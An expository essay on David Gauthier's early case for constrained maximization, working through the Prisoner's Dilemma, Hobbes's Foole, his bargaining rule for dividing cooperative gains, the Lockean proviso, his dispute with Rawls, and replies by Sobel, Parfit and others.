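# David Gauthier's early case for constrained maximization: "Rational Cooperation" (1974) and "Reason and Maximization" (1975)

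## What problem was Gauthier trying to solve?

David Gauthier (1932–2023) was a Canadian philosopher who taught at the University of Toronto until 1980 and then at the University of Pittsburgh. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *David Gauthier in memoriam*, he worked throughout his career on how morality, self-interest and rationality are related. In "Rational Cooperation" (1974) he proposed a rule for dividing what people gain by cooperating, and in "Reason and Maximization" (1975) he argued that rational people keep an agreement to cooperate even when they would gain by breaking it. He drew on both papers in his best-known book, *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which presents a contractarian theory of morality, one that derives moral rules from what rational people would agree to.

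Gauthier started from the economists' view that a rational person chooses whatever best serves his own ends. A person acting alone in fixed circumstances can easily choose this way. But when two people interact and both choose this way, they can both end up worse off than if neither had.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Stating the problem exactly requires a measure of how well each person does. Utility is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome. Gauthier's lecture *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983) likens utility to temperature, where one may choose any zero and any size of degree but must then keep to them. We therefore cannot tell from two people's utilities which of them is happier. Maximizing one's own utility also need not be selfish in the everyday sense. The egoist in that lecture may want anything, as long as his wants do not simply depend on what other people want.

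Now suppose that two people, A and B, can each either cooperate or defect. A's utility stands first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

The scale runs from 0 for each person's worst outcome to 1 for his best. A person who gives mutual cooperation a utility of 2/3 is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a two-thirds chance of his best outcome and a one-third chance of his worst.

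If B cooperates, A gets 2/3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1/3 by defecting. A gets 1/3 more by defecting in both cases, so A doesn't need to predict what B will do. B is in the same position and defects too. Each then gets 1/3, when each could have had 2/3. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Mutual defection leaves both worse off because each gains 1/3 by his own defection but loses 2/3 by the other's.

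Gauthier described the situation with two terms from economics and game theory, which he defined in the 1970s (quoted in Uzan-Milofsky 2006, *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*). An outcome is optimal if any alternative that is better for one person is worse for another. An outcome is an equilibrium if nobody can do better for himself by changing only his own way of acting. In the table, mutual defection is the only equilibrium and the only outcome that is not optimal. So whatever outcome A and B might sensibly agree on, at least one of them has a reason to abandon it.

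### Hobbes's Foole

The question is much older than game theory. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), "Of Other Laws of Nature", Thomas Hobbes states as a law of nature that people must perform their covenants, then considers an objection from the Foole (philosophers have kept the seventeenth-century spelling). The Foole grants that covenants exist and that people call it injustice to break them, but he asks why injustice should be unreasonable. He argues that each person is responsible for his own preservation and contentment, so breaking a covenant is "not against reason, when it conduced to one's benefit". One of his examples is an heir who kills his father, the king, to get the crown.

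Zenzinger, in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, presents the challenge as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one party moves first. Suppose A has already cooperated. B will get 2/3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and has nothing more to fear from A. The Foole asks why B should take the 2/3. If no one can give B a reason, A can foresee that B will defect and will not cooperate in the first place.

Hobbes replied that we should judge an action by what the agent could foresee, so a lucky result does not make a reckless act reasonable. He added that in a condition of war no one survives by his own strength alone, so everyone needs confederates. A person who breaks his covenant, and so declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so, can enter or stay in a society only through other people's mistakes, which he cannot count on. A rebel who tries to seize a crown cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and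 by succeeding he would teach others to do the same to him.

In *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), his book on Hobbes, Gauthier read this as the claim that a breach may in fact benefit the person who commits it, but no one can expect it to. Whether that is true depends on numbers Hobbes did not have. Defection brings an extra 1/3. Suppose the defector would lose 2 on the same scale if he were excluded from society. If the chance of discovery is one in two, his expected loss is 1, which is more than he gains, and Hobbes is right; but if the chance is one in ten, his expected loss is 1/5, which is less than he gains, and the Foole is right. Uzan-Milofsky presses this point and adds that betrayals are harder to notice in larger societies.

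Besides this reply, Hobbes relied on enforcement. He wrote that before the words "just" and "unjust" can apply, there must be a coercive power that compels everyone to keep their covenants by the terror of a punishment greater than the benefit of breaking them. In the table, a fine worth 1/2 for defecting would be enough. Defecting against a cooperator would then bring 1/2 instead of 1, and defecting against a defector would bring less than 0, so each person would do better to cooperate whatever the other does. The sovereign secures cooperation by changing the payoffs so that A and B are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

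Gauthier had already complained in *Practical Reasoning* (1963), as Uzan-Milofsky reports, that once Hobbes brings in a sovereign, the making of the covenant no longer explains why anyone is bound by it. On Hobbes's account, I keep my word because I fear punishment, not because I gave it. In *The Logic of Leviathan* Gauthier held that obligation comes from the act of covenanting itself. But he also found that little distinctively moral remains in Hobbes's moral terms if one reads them in the light of his psychology, in which self-preservation is everybody's basic end. A person then has no obligation to keep a covenant once keeping it has become contrary to reason. As Uzan-Milofsky summarizes it, Hobbes gave the Foole a political answer, and Gauthier wanted a moral one that would show that people can take on the constraint as their own.

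A defender of Hobbes might ask why the motive matters if people keep their covenants. Part of Gauthier's answer, which Zenzinger takes from *Morals by Agreement*, is that maintaining a sovereign uses up some of the gains from cooperation. If it reduces A's and B's payoffs by 1/10 each, they get 17/30 instead of the 20/30 they would get by cooperating without enforcement. Yet 17/30 is far better than 1/3, and Zenzinger rightly observes that Hobbes could deny that people as they are can do any better. Gauthier's objection works only if people can cooperate without enforcement, which is what he had to prove.

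### "Morality and Advantage"

In *Morality and Advantage* (1967), Gauthier had approached the same difficulty by starting from morality. Kurt Baier had argued in *The Moral Point of View* (1958) that moral rules exist to overrule self-interest whenever everyone would benefit if everyone set it aside. This sounds close to a contradiction, because a morality that is good for each of us looks like prudence, and it is hard to see how one that requires real sacrifices can be good for each of us. Gauthier thought Baier had never asked how morality could both require real sacrifices and be good for each of us, and he set out to show that it could.

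Gauthier worked with a claim somewhat stronger than Baier's own, which he called "the thesis". It says that morality is a system of principles that benefits everyone if everyone accepts and acts on it, although acting on it requires some people to perform disadvantageous acts. A disadvantageous act is one that leaves the agent worse off than something else he could have done, with no compensation later. The system benefits everyone only if each person does better under it than with no system at all, and also better than under a similar system without the disadvantageous acts. It follows that each person must gain more from other people's sacrifices than he loses by his own. Under a rule of truth-telling, for instance, a person performs a disadvantageous act when he tells a truth that harms his interests to someone who could never have discovered the lie. Honesty that earns him a good reputation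 doesn't count, because the reputation compensates him later.

Gauthier used a disarmament pact as his model. Two countries in an arms race agree to disarm, but each would most like to keep its weapons while the other disarms. He ranked the four outcomes for each country in the same order as the payoffs in the table above, and noted that the result was a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma. He then asked what prudent governments would do.

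If violations are open, A's government knows that B will answer a violation with one of its own. Violating would then leave A with 1/3 instead of the 1 it would get if B kept the pact, so a prudent government in A keeps it too. If violations are secret, B cannot respond to them, and A does better to violate whatever B does. Prudent governments will therefore "adhere openly and violate secretly". Both lose as a result, provided that each suffers more from the other's hidden weapons than it gains from its own. Gauthier thought this plausible and did not claim to prove it, but he needed only a possible case. The case fits the thesis because a pact that covers secret weapons is better for both countries than no pact or a pact that covers only what inspectors can see, yet it requires acts that no prudent government would perform. Each government would even have an interest in opening its own arsenals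 to the other's inspectors, if it could, since that would make the pact safe for both to keep.

So the thesis is consistent, but a moral person still does worse than he would by being prudent. This is expected when the others are merely prudent, but Gauthier finds that it is also true when they are moral. When others cooperate, he gets 2/3 by cooperating too, and he could have had 1 by being prudent. As long as his choice does not affect theirs, he always does better to be prudent.

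Gauthier concluded that the question "Why should we be moral?" combines two questions. The first is why all of us should be moral rather than all of us prudent, and it can be answered by appeal to advantage, since everyone does better if all are moral (2/3) than if all are prudent (1/3). The second is why each person should be moral himself, and considerations of advantage give him reason not to be. Baier had treated the answer to the first question as an answer to the second. Gauthier wrote that anyone who asks for a reason to be moral from outside morality will not get one. He saw nothing odd in this, because it would be stranger if considerations of advantage could justify a real disadvantage.

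At the end of his life, Gauthier returned to something near this position. In a review of Gauthier's 2022 essay collection, *Hobbes & Political Contractarianism*, Cohen reports that Gauthier held that covenants create reasons of their own that cannot be reduced to reasons of advantage. Cohen worries that the Foole then makes no mistake in his reasoning and merely fails to see a kind of reason that other people see. The papers of the 1970s are more ambitious because in them Gauthier tried to answer the Foole in terms of advantage.

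Gauthier had some of the materials for that attempt in 1967, when he asked what must be added to a prudent man to get one who can keep the disarmament pact. His answer was the "prudent but trustworthy" man, who accepts that if he agreed to do something, and agreeing was to his advantage, he ought to do it even if doing it turns out not to be to his advantage. A footnote explains that one finds the advantage in agreeing by comparing promising and performing with not promising at all, which in the table is 2/3 against 1/3. Promising and then defecting would bring 1, but Gauthier did not count this because it is an advantage in saying that one will cooperate, not in agreeing to. The Foole would ask why he should leave the best option out of the comparison, and the 1967 paper gives him no reason of the only kind he recognizes.

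This man's trustworthiness also has a limit. Suppose country A's scientists invent a missile defence that A can install in secret, so that A would now do better if both countries broke the pact than if both kept it. A prudent but trustworthy government keeps an agreement only while it considers the agreement advantageous, so it would no longer keep this one. To stay in the pact, A would need to be trustworthy without that qualification, willing to keep an agreement it made in the hope of gain even after that hope has failed. Gauthier thought that people commonly expect this of a moral person. He added that such people, if they know one another, can probably make profitable agreements that are closed to everyone else, because each can rely on the others even if their hopes are disappointed.

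A second shortcoming troubled him more. The prudent but trustworthy man accepts limits on what he may do only where he expects to profit from them, and he has no concern with fairness. Suppose A and B deal with each other many times under a pact in which both cooperate three times out of four, and the fourth time A defects while B cooperates. With the payoffs in the table, A averages 3/4 and B averages 1/2. Both do better than the 1/3 they would get without a pact, and B makes real sacrifices. The pact therefore satisfies the thesis as well as an equal one would, and the thesis gives B no ground for complaint.

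The 1967 paper thus left Gauthier with two questions. The first was how rational people should share the gains of an agreement when many divisions would leave all of them better off. The second, the Foole's question, was why anyone who wants the most for himself should comply with the agreement once the others have done their part.

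## How should the gains of cooperation be divided?

People have to settle how to divide the gains of an agreement only if they need an agreement, and Gauthier held that often they don't. When an optimal outcome is also an equilibrium, each person will stick to it once he expects the others to, so they only have to arrive at it together. Gauthier called this coordination and discussed it in a separate paper, "Coordination" (1975).

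### When people need an agreement

Gauthier's example, which the economist Sugden retells in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, takes place in 1910. A is travelling from Leicester to London, and B has promised to meet the train that arrives at 12.05. They both realize, too late to send word, that two trains arrive at 12.05, a Midland Railway train at St Pancras and a Great Central train at Marylebone. Neither cares which station they use. Suppose each gets 5 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Meeting at either station is then optimal. It is also an equilibrium, because if A is on the Midland train, for example, B can do no better than go to St Pancras. A and B have nothing to bargain over, and neither would be tempted to break a promise to meet.

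A and B still have to pick the same station. The Midland carried more passengers, so its train stands out, but Gauthier denied that this alone gives A a reason to take it, since the number of other passengers doesn't affect anyone's utility. He suggested that A and B instead see the choice as one between taking the train that stands out and picking a train at random. If both take the one that stands out, they meet and get 5 each. If either picks at random, they meet half the time and each can expect 2.5. One equilibrium is now better for both than any other, and under what Gauthier called the Principle of Coordination, each person should do his part in it.

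Sugden objects that this draws the line between coordination and cooperation in the wrong place. Suppose two footballers get 11 each if both go right, 10 each if both go left, and nothing otherwise. Going right is best for one only if the other goes right too, so a player who asks "What should I do, given what I expect of him?" gets no answer. With the Principle of Coordination, the players can answer a different question, "What should we do?", which people also ask when they make an agreement. Sugden would therefore use the same kind of reasoning for coordination and cooperation. His criticism of Gauthier's claim that coordination needs only individual maximizing seems right. But it doesn't address the problem of division, because what is best for one footballer is best for the other.

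In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, no optimal outcome is an equilibrium. A and B cannot reach an optimal outcome just by forming the right expectations of each other, so they need an agreement.

### The rule of proportionate gain

"Rational Cooperation" (1974) proposes terms for such an agreement. In the passages that Uzan-Milofsky quotes, Gauthier describes society as an instrument that individuals accept to get benefits they could not get without it. For him, cooperation is rational only if it produces those benefits (the "productive condition") and shares them on terms that each person has reason to accept (the "distributive condition").

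Nobody has reason to accept less than he could get on his own. Gauthier uses the term "minimal cooperative utility" for the point at which a person begins to prefer acting on an agreement to maximizing directly. Someone who is strong, clever and hard-working would do better without society than someone who is none of these things, so his minimum is higher. Gauthier's theory takes such natural inequalities as given.

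The numbers in this example of Gauthier's rule are not his own. Without an agreement, A gets a utility of 10 and B gets 4, which is the baseline. By cooperating, they can reach any point on a line that runs straight from (10, 14) to (26, 12) and then straight to (30, 4), with A's utility first. Every point on the line is optimal, since moving along it always helps one of them and hurts the other. A could gain at most 20, if B gained nothing, and B could gain at most 10, if A gained nothing.

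Gauthier's rule, which he came to call maximin relative benefit, is to express each person's gain as a fraction of the most that person could have gained, and to choose the outcome where the smallest fraction is as large as possible. At (26, 12), A gains 16 out of 20 and B gains 8 out of 10, so each gets 80% of his possible gain. Any move towards (30, 4) takes B below 80%, and any move towards (10, 14) takes A below it, so the rule picks (26, 12).

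The rule uses fractions because utilities have no common unit. If we double every number on B's scale, B's preferences stay the same, and B gains 16 out of 20 at the same outcome, which is still 80%. A rule that gave A and B equal amounts of utility would pick a different outcome after the doubling, moving from about (18.9, 12.9) to (26, 12).

A ends up with far more than B, and Gauthier knew that this could look like rewarding people for being strong. He answered that his theory gives people equal shares of the benefits after taking their natural inequalities into account, which differs from giving them unequal shares in proportion to those inequalities. If the numbers stood for sacks of grain, proportional shares would give A two and a half times as much of the gain as B, because he starts with two and a half times as much, and they would end at about (26.7, 10.7). Gauthier's rule ignores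 that ratio. In *Morals by Agreement* he argued that if people jointly produce a fixed amount of a good that they can divide freely, and everyone's contribution is needed, the rule gives them all equal shares of it, however unequal they were to begin with.

Gauthier thought rational people would accept no stronger form of equality, because it would require some of them to make proportionately greater sacrifices than others. He concluded that rational cooperation need not require everything we ordinarily think right, and that whatever part of morality we cannot bring under it "we regard as irrational, and cease to consider moral".

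This conclusion is drastic, given that it rests on a rule for sharing a surplus. Under the rule, children and disabled people who cannot help produce the surplus have no claim to it, and Uzan-Milofsky notes that many critics have found this unacceptable. Gauthier himself was less comfortable with the conclusion five years later. In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979), he still held that only constraints that benefit everyone can be justified by appeal to people's preferences, but he added that we are unwilling to give up some of the principles this leaves without a justification.

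### The disagreement with Rawls

The obvious rival was the American philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* had appeared in 1971. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or position. He argued that they would choose the difference principle, which requires making the worst-off as well off as possible. Gauthier agreed with Rawls that the theory of justice is part of the theory of rational choice, and that society is a venture for mutual advantage. But he argued in "Justice and Natural Endowment" (1974) that the difference principle does not follow from these premises.

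Gauthier began with what people behind the veil still know. A person there does not know which talents he has, but he knows that he has some and that people would fare differently without an agreement. He can therefore take the no-agreement outcome into account, even though he cannot tell how he would fare in it. Gauthier then required that whatever is rational to accept behind the veil must still be rational for everyone after it lifts. A talented person who learns what he could have had without the agreement will want as much as he can get of what cooperation adds, and he will not take a proportionately smaller share just to make everyone's total more equal. Under the difference principle, Gauthier said, he would find that his talents were used mainly to benefit less talented people. In a note to *Reason and Maximization*, Gauthier (1975) described the essay as an attempt to show that Rawls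 had failed to grasp what a rational morality implies.

As Uzan-Milofsky reports, Gauthier later showed that two changes turn Rawls's principle into Gauthier's own. The first is to consider people's gains over the baseline instead of their totals. The second is to measure each gain as a fraction of the most that person could have gained. The changes have a large effect in the example, where the numbers again stand for sacks of grain so that we can compare A's with B's.

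| What the rule makes as large as possible | Result | A's share of his possible gain | B's share of his possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller total (Rawls) | 13.6, 13.6 | 18% | 96% |
| The smaller gain (first change) | 18.9, 12.9 | 44% | 89% |
| The smaller proportionate gain (both changes) | 26, 12 | 80% | 80% |

Rawls had anticipated the complaint, and replied that nobody could have a satisfactory life without social cooperation and that the better-off can expect others to cooperate willingly only on reasonable terms. The better-off should regard themselves as already compensated by advantages to which no one had a prior claim. Gauthier's talented person does claim those advantages, or at least whatever they would have brought him on his own. Gauthier thought Rawls could dismiss that claim only because he had assumed from the start that the parties were "free and equal moral persons",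 and so had put morality into the choice that was supposed to produce it. Rawls would not have denied this, since he did not set out to derive justice from the preferences of people who know exactly what they can get. Gauthier's argument has little force against someone who doesn't think justice must be derived that way.

According to *On the Scope of Egalitarian Justice*, readers often miss that Rawls, like Gauthier, rejects the principle of redress, which would have society compensate people for natural inequalities. A and B come out equal in the first row only because, with these numbers, no inequality would help whoever had less. Rawls and Gauthier disagree here about whether people may bring what they could have had alone into the agreement as something already theirs.

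### From gains to concessions

In 1974 Gauthier presented his rule largely as a correction of Rawls. By 1979 he was deriving it from the way rational people would bargain, and he stated it in terms of each person's concession. Each person has a range that runs from what he gets with no agreement up to the most he could get while the others gain next to nothing, and his concession is the fraction of that range he gives up. At (26, 12), A and B each concede 20%. At (18, 13), A would concede 60% and B only 10%, and at (28, 8), B would concede 60% and A only 10%.

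The largest concession that an outcome requires of anyone is therefore smallest at (26, 12), where it is 20%. Gauthier argued that rational people will settle there. They can't agree unless someone concedes at least 20%. If it were not rational for A to concede that much, it would not be rational for B either, since they are equally rational, and they could not agree. But both have reason to want an agreement, so it must be rational to concede 20%. Nobody needs to concede more, so conceding more can't be rational. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by Agreement*, called this principle minimax relative concession. It gives the same answer as the 1974 rule, because the fraction a person gains and the fraction he concedes always add up to one. Gauthier took this to show that the rational bargain is also the fair one.

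If A and B are equally rational, they should accept the same rule, but it does not follow that the rule must measure concessions as fractions of a range. The mathematician John Nash had proposed choosing the outcome with the largest product of the two gains, and his rule does not favour either party by name any more than Gauthier's does. (Gauthier said that his own account paralleled a later solution by Kalai and Smorodinsky.) Uzan-Milofsky adds that one real bargainer may need an agreement more than the other. Someone who can easily wait has little reason to match the other's concession, and Gauthier removes much of this advantage by assuming that his bargainers know everything about one another, never bluff and never make threats.

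### Where the baseline comes from

Every version of the rule measures gains from a baseline, but we have not yet considered how A came to have 10 and B only 4. Gauthier recognized the importance of this in 1979, when he imagined a planet with two islands. On one, the Purple People have built a just and prosperous society. On the other, the Green People have squandered their resources and are close to collapse. The Purples discover the Greens and find that they could wipe them out without risking retaliation. A party among the Purples, the Hobbists, argues that they should do so and take what the Greens have left. If that is what would happen without an agreement, the Purples have nothing to gain from one, and the rule never applies. Gauthier thought the Hobbists were wrong but admitted that he had no defence against them without some limit on the baseline.

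Gauthier found a baseline for measuring the gains of cooperation in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). John Locke had written in the seventeenth century that a person may take land for himself as long as he leaves "enough, and as good" for others, and Nozick read this as a ban on making other people worse off. Gauthier's version, the Lockean proviso, forbids worsening another person's situation except where necessary to avoid worsening one's own. A has worsened B's situation if B would have fared better had A been absent. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier therefore rejected the baselines used by the economists James Buchanan and John Harsanyi. Buchanan had used what people would have if they did not cooperate, which may include the proceeds of force and fraud. Harsanyi had used the outcome if each carried out his threats.

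The proviso does not correct for differences in talent. Gauthier pictured sixteen Robinson Crusoes, each on his own island, some clever and some stupid, some strong and some weak, some on rich islands and some on poor ones. None of them has made any other worse off, so none owes the others anything. But in another of his examples, two people fish the same river, and the one upstream dumps his waste in the water, which saves him money and harms the one downstream. Here the proviso applies, and the polluter must stop or pay compensation.

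Suppose that A is upstream and B downstream, that 4 of A's 10 come from dumping, and that the dumping leaves B 4 worse off. The corrected baseline is (6, 8). If B can never get more than 14, his greatest possible gain is now 6. A can get at most 28 while B keeps 8, so A's greatest possible gain is 22. The rule now picks about (22.3, 12.5), giving each about 74% of his possible gain. Compared with (26, 12), A loses 3.7 and B gains about half a point. Nash's rule would have left them at (26, 12), so how much a fair baseline helps B depends on the bargaining rule.

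Gauthier wanted a fair baseline because he wanted people to keep their agreements willingly. If the baseline is unfair, even a fair bargain passes the unfairness on to the result. If A and B bargain from (10, 4), B starts with less than the 8 he would have had if A had never come to the river, and the terms he gets reflect what A took from him. Gauthier held that people in B's position have no reason to comply voluntarily with such terms. They may accept the terms under pressure but will break them when the pressure ends, so cooperation would need the enforcement that Gauthier hoped to avoid.

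It is less clear why A should give up his advantage. If he can go back to dumping whenever he likes, B's real alternative to the unfair agreement is 4, which is much worse than the 12 it offers. Uzan-Milofsky finds that Gauthier gives the stronger party no adequate reason of his own to give up the advantage. She also thinks his defence is circular, since he justifies the proviso by appeal to minimax relative concession, which cannot be applied until there is a baseline. Gauthier's best answer is that A needs B's willing cooperation. A gets 22.3 on fair terms, but only 10 if he goes on dumping and B refuses to deal with him, so he does well to accept the proviso if B will not cooperate without it. But Gauthier conceded that the proviso binds people only as far as cooperation leaves them better off than they would be without it. The Purple People would do better to destroy the Greens than to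 trade with them, so this argument gives them no reason to spare them.

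## Why should a maximizer keep an agreement that it would pay to break?

Fair terms do not by themselves give anyone a reason to keep an agreement. Suppose A and B have agreed to cooperate in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, and B has done his part. A has no complaint about the terms, yet he would get 1 by defecting and only 2/3 by keeping his word. In "Reason and Maximization" Gauthier tried to show that it would be irrational for A to defect.

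### Does maximizing defeat itself?

Gauthier asked whether economists are right to equate rationality with maximizing utility, as they do in their model of economic man. The answer matters to moral philosophers too, because Gauthier found the same view among contractarians and utilitarians. Contractarians held that rational people enter society to increase their own well-being, and utilitarians held that a rational person seeks the greatest happiness of mankind and finds his own happiness in it.

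Gauthier then considered an argument, which Uzan-Milofsky reconstructs, that maximizing one's own utility fails by its own standard. If it is rational for A to maximize his utility, it is rational for everyone, so A must judge B rational when B does the same. But if it is rational for everyone to maximize, then when everyone does, each person should get as much as he can, given what the others get. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, A gets 1/3 when both defect, and he could have had 2/3 without B getting any less. So A is wrong to judge that it is rational for everyone to maximize, and since that includes him, he is wrong about himself too.

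Gauthier rejected this argument because it rests on how B's action affects A. B's defection harms A, but whether B acted rationally depends on the result for B, who did better than he would have by cooperating. A can consistently regret what B did and still call it rational. In a note, Gauthier accused the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare of a similar mistake, confusing the person who acts with the person affected.

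The view that rational people maximize their own utility is consistent, but Gauthier thought it inadequate because it rules out agreements that would benefit everyone. Two people who know that they both maximize on every occasion cannot make an agreement that requires either of them not to maximize. Gauthier concluded that the connection between rationality and maximizing must be less direct.

### Acting on an agreement

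Gauthier distinguished two ways people can act. They act independently when each picks a principle of action for himself, even if they all pick the same one. They act interdependently when they agree on a principle and all act on it. He gave one condition of rationality for each way of acting.

Under Gauthier's condition of straightforward maximization, a person acting independently acts rationally only if no other available action has a greater expected utility for him. Under his condition of constrained maximization, a person acting interdependently acts rationally only if no combination of actions by the people involved would give him more expected utility without giving one of the others less. If two people both satisfy this second condition, the outcome is optimal, because no other outcome could be better for one of them without being worse for the other.

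The following table applies both conditions to what A does.

| Outcome | Utilities (A, B) | Does A meet the condition for independent action? | Does A meet the condition for interdependent action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2/3, 2/3 | No | Yes |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0, 1 | No | Yes |
| A defects, B cooperates | 1, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Both defect | 1/3, 1/3 | Yes | No |

The condition for interdependent action rules out mutual defection, because mutual cooperation would be better for A and no worse for B, but it rules out nothing else. When A defects and B cooperates, A gets 1, the most A can get. When A cooperates and B defects, A gets nothing, but any other outcome would give B less than the 1 he gets. The condition would therefore allow an agreement that B should always let A exploit him. It would also allow A to breach a fair agreement that B has already kept. The Foole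 recommends this breach, and it is the only case in the table that meets both conditions.

Gauthier offered these only as necessary conditions. He wrote in one note that he would not give a sufficient condition, and in another he referred readers to "Rational Cooperation", whose rule for dividing gains selects one of the many optimal outcomes. Here the baseline is 1/3 each. The most that A can average over many dealings while B still gets his 1/3 is 5/6, if both cooperate half the time and A exploits B the other half. The greatest possible gain for each is therefore 1/2. Mutual cooperation gives each a gain of 1/3, or 67% of the possible gain. An agreement under which A defects every fourth time is also optimal, but it gives A 83% of his possible gain and B only 33%, so the rule excludes it. The rule also excludes an agreement under which A always exploits B, because B would end up below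 his baseline.

Gauthier could use the two papers together to explain what is wrong with A's breach. The outcome is optimal, but A has stopped acting on the principle he and B agreed on, and B would never have agreed to A's new principle. This objection matters to A only if he has some reason to act on an agreed principle when one of his own would benefit him more.

Gauthier requires a constrained maximizer to carry out an agreement only if all the parties expect one another to carry it out. Sobel (1975), in *Interaction Problems for Utility Maximizers*, the first published reply to the paper, suspected that this condition could stop agreements from working at all. Suppose A will cooperate only if he expects B to, and B only if he expects A to. If each knows this about the other, neither has a basis for expecting the other to cooperate.

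A and B may now have only a coordination problem, since each will cooperate if he expects the other to, and both prefer mutual cooperation. But Sobel also rejected Gauthier's argument that rational people will reach the outcome they both prefer. In "The Impossibility of Egoism" (1974), Gauthier had reasoned that two maximizers who know everything about each other can treat their decisions as a joint decision, because each will decide as the other does. Sobel objected that the same reasoning would lead them to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Gauthier agreed that maximizers defect. A's choice has no influence on B's, however alike they are. This is a difficulty for the theory's perfectly informed agents, but ordinary people have less trouble, because they can base their expectations on how others have behaved before.

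### Choosing a standard

Gauthier's reason for A to act on the agreed principle depends on people being able to choose their own standard of rationality. He thought these standards come from how society brings people up and are not fixed in human nature. He wrote that someone who cannot examine his own standard critically is rational "in only a restricted and mechanical sense", in a passage that Darwall (1986) quotes at length in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*. Gauthier had begun the paper by agreeing with David Hume that reason is the slave of the passions, and he now agreed with Immanuel Kant that in a deeper sense reason is freedom.

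Suppose A is a straightforward maximizer who is deciding what standard to live by. If he stays as he is, people who know this will not rely on his promises, and he will get a utility of 1/3 in each Prisoner's Dilemma he faces. If he becomes a constrained maximizer, others like him will make agreements with him and he will get 2/3. Since A wants as much utility as he can get, by his own standard of rationality he should replace that standard with constrained maximization. Gauthier held that even economic man would make this choice.

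This gives Gauthier the answer to the Foole that he lacked in 1967. If others can tell what A's standard is, a straightforward maximizer never gets the chance to make an agreement and profit by breaking it. This answer depends on the assumption that others can tell, which, as Darwall notes, Gauthier neither stated nor defended in 1975.

Once A has changed his standard, he can use the new one to justify keeping his word to B. Gauthier described this as a change from prudence to morality. The prudent man, he wrote, "considers it rational to become moral, but not rational to be moral". The moral man cares just as much about his own well-being, but he has seen that if he attends to nothing else, he cannot take part in agreements that would benefit him. Gauthier thought that Hobbes's subjects, who obey out of fear, never make this change and so remain in the state of nature, though they appear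 to live in a society.

But A might get the same benefits without a new standard of rationality if, as Darwall suggests, he came to want to keep his agreements. If keeping his word to a cooperative partner were worth an extra 1/2 to him, cooperating with B would bring him 7/6 and defecting only 1. He would then cooperate as a straightforward maximizer, and anyone who knew what he wanted could rely on him. Sobel, who had noticed the same possibility, thought it was hard to say whether constrained maximization differs from this, and that the question was probably not very important. The difference seems important to Gauthier's argument, though, because the Prisoner's Dilemma gives A no reason to revise his theory of rationality if revising his wants would do as well. Duncan MacIntosh later developed a similar theory, on which it is rational to adopt a different aim when doing so serves the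 original one.

Gauthier wanted to explain constraint without appealing to a change in what people want. In a note he adjusted his account of preference for interdependent action, so that what a person does shows what he prefers only when we take the agreement into account. On this account A can keep the agreement while still preferring 1 to 2/3. Although this fits Gauthier's earlier view that morality requires real sacrifices, since someone who gets 7/6 by cooperating is not making one, it doesn't show that A needs to make a sacrifice.

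### Kagan's dilemma

Sobel had a more basic objection. He accepted that maximizers might have reason to change themselves, but argued that Gauthier had identified bad effects of being a maximizer, not a fault in the theory that maximizing is rational.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan turned this into a dilemma in a letter to Derek Parfit, who reports it in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. The claim that an action is rational only if it maximizes the agent's expected utility is either true or false. If it is true, A acts irrationally when he takes 2/3 instead of 1, so constrained maximization is false, because it implies that he acts rationally. If the claim is false, constrained maximization may be true, but Gauthier cannot support it by showing that a false theory implies that agents should adopt it.

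Parfit does not deny that A should become trustworthy if he can. Becoming trustworthy is an action, and if it maximizes A's expected utility, a straightforward maximizer will approve of it. The two theories disagree only about whether A's later conduct is rational. Gauthier holds that A acts rationally each time he keeps his word to his own disadvantage, while a straightforward maximizer would say that A has sensibly made himself into someone who sometimes acts irrationally.

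Perhaps A can't make himself keep his word while he thinks it irrational, and so must also change his mind about rationality. Parfit allows that this may happen, but points out that A then has the wrong kind of reason for his new belief. A benefits from believing that keeping his word is rational, but this benefit is not evidence that it is rational. In a later reply to Parfit, Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards people for their beliefs about rationality, and admitted that it could be rational to hold false ones. The demon might reward the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. Different people might also benefit from contradictory beliefs, which can't all be true. Parfit concludes that if Gauthier can show only that it is useful to believe that acting morally is rational, this belief may be no more than "a useful illusion".

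A defender of the 1975 paper could answer that Gauthier wrote of choosing a standard, and that we choose standards, like tools, for what they do. Parfit replies that even if theories of rationality are neither true nor false, we must still be able to accept one and reject another, and our grounds for doing so must bear on what the theory says. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, makes a similar point about desires. He thinks people can rationally want to be rich even if they are sure that only those who don't want wealth ever get it. They would benefit from losing the desire, but that doesn't make it irrational.

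Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, answers the dilemma by arguing that straightforward and constrained maximization conflict only about some choices. In *Morals by Agreement* Gauthier distinguished parametric choices, such as whether to take an umbrella, in which a person treats everything except his own action as fixed, from strategic ones, in which his choice depends on what he expects others to choose and theirs on what they expect of him. Straightforward and constrained maximizers make the same parametric choices. A's choice of policy can be parametric, because although it will affect his later dealings with people, he need not be dealing with anyone when he makes it. So straightforward maximization can be correct about that choice even if constrained maximization is the correct theory overall, and in that case A has some reason to follow its recommendation. Gauthier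 could have given part of this reply in 1975, since he already held that the two standards coincide in the state of nature, before anyone has made an agreement.

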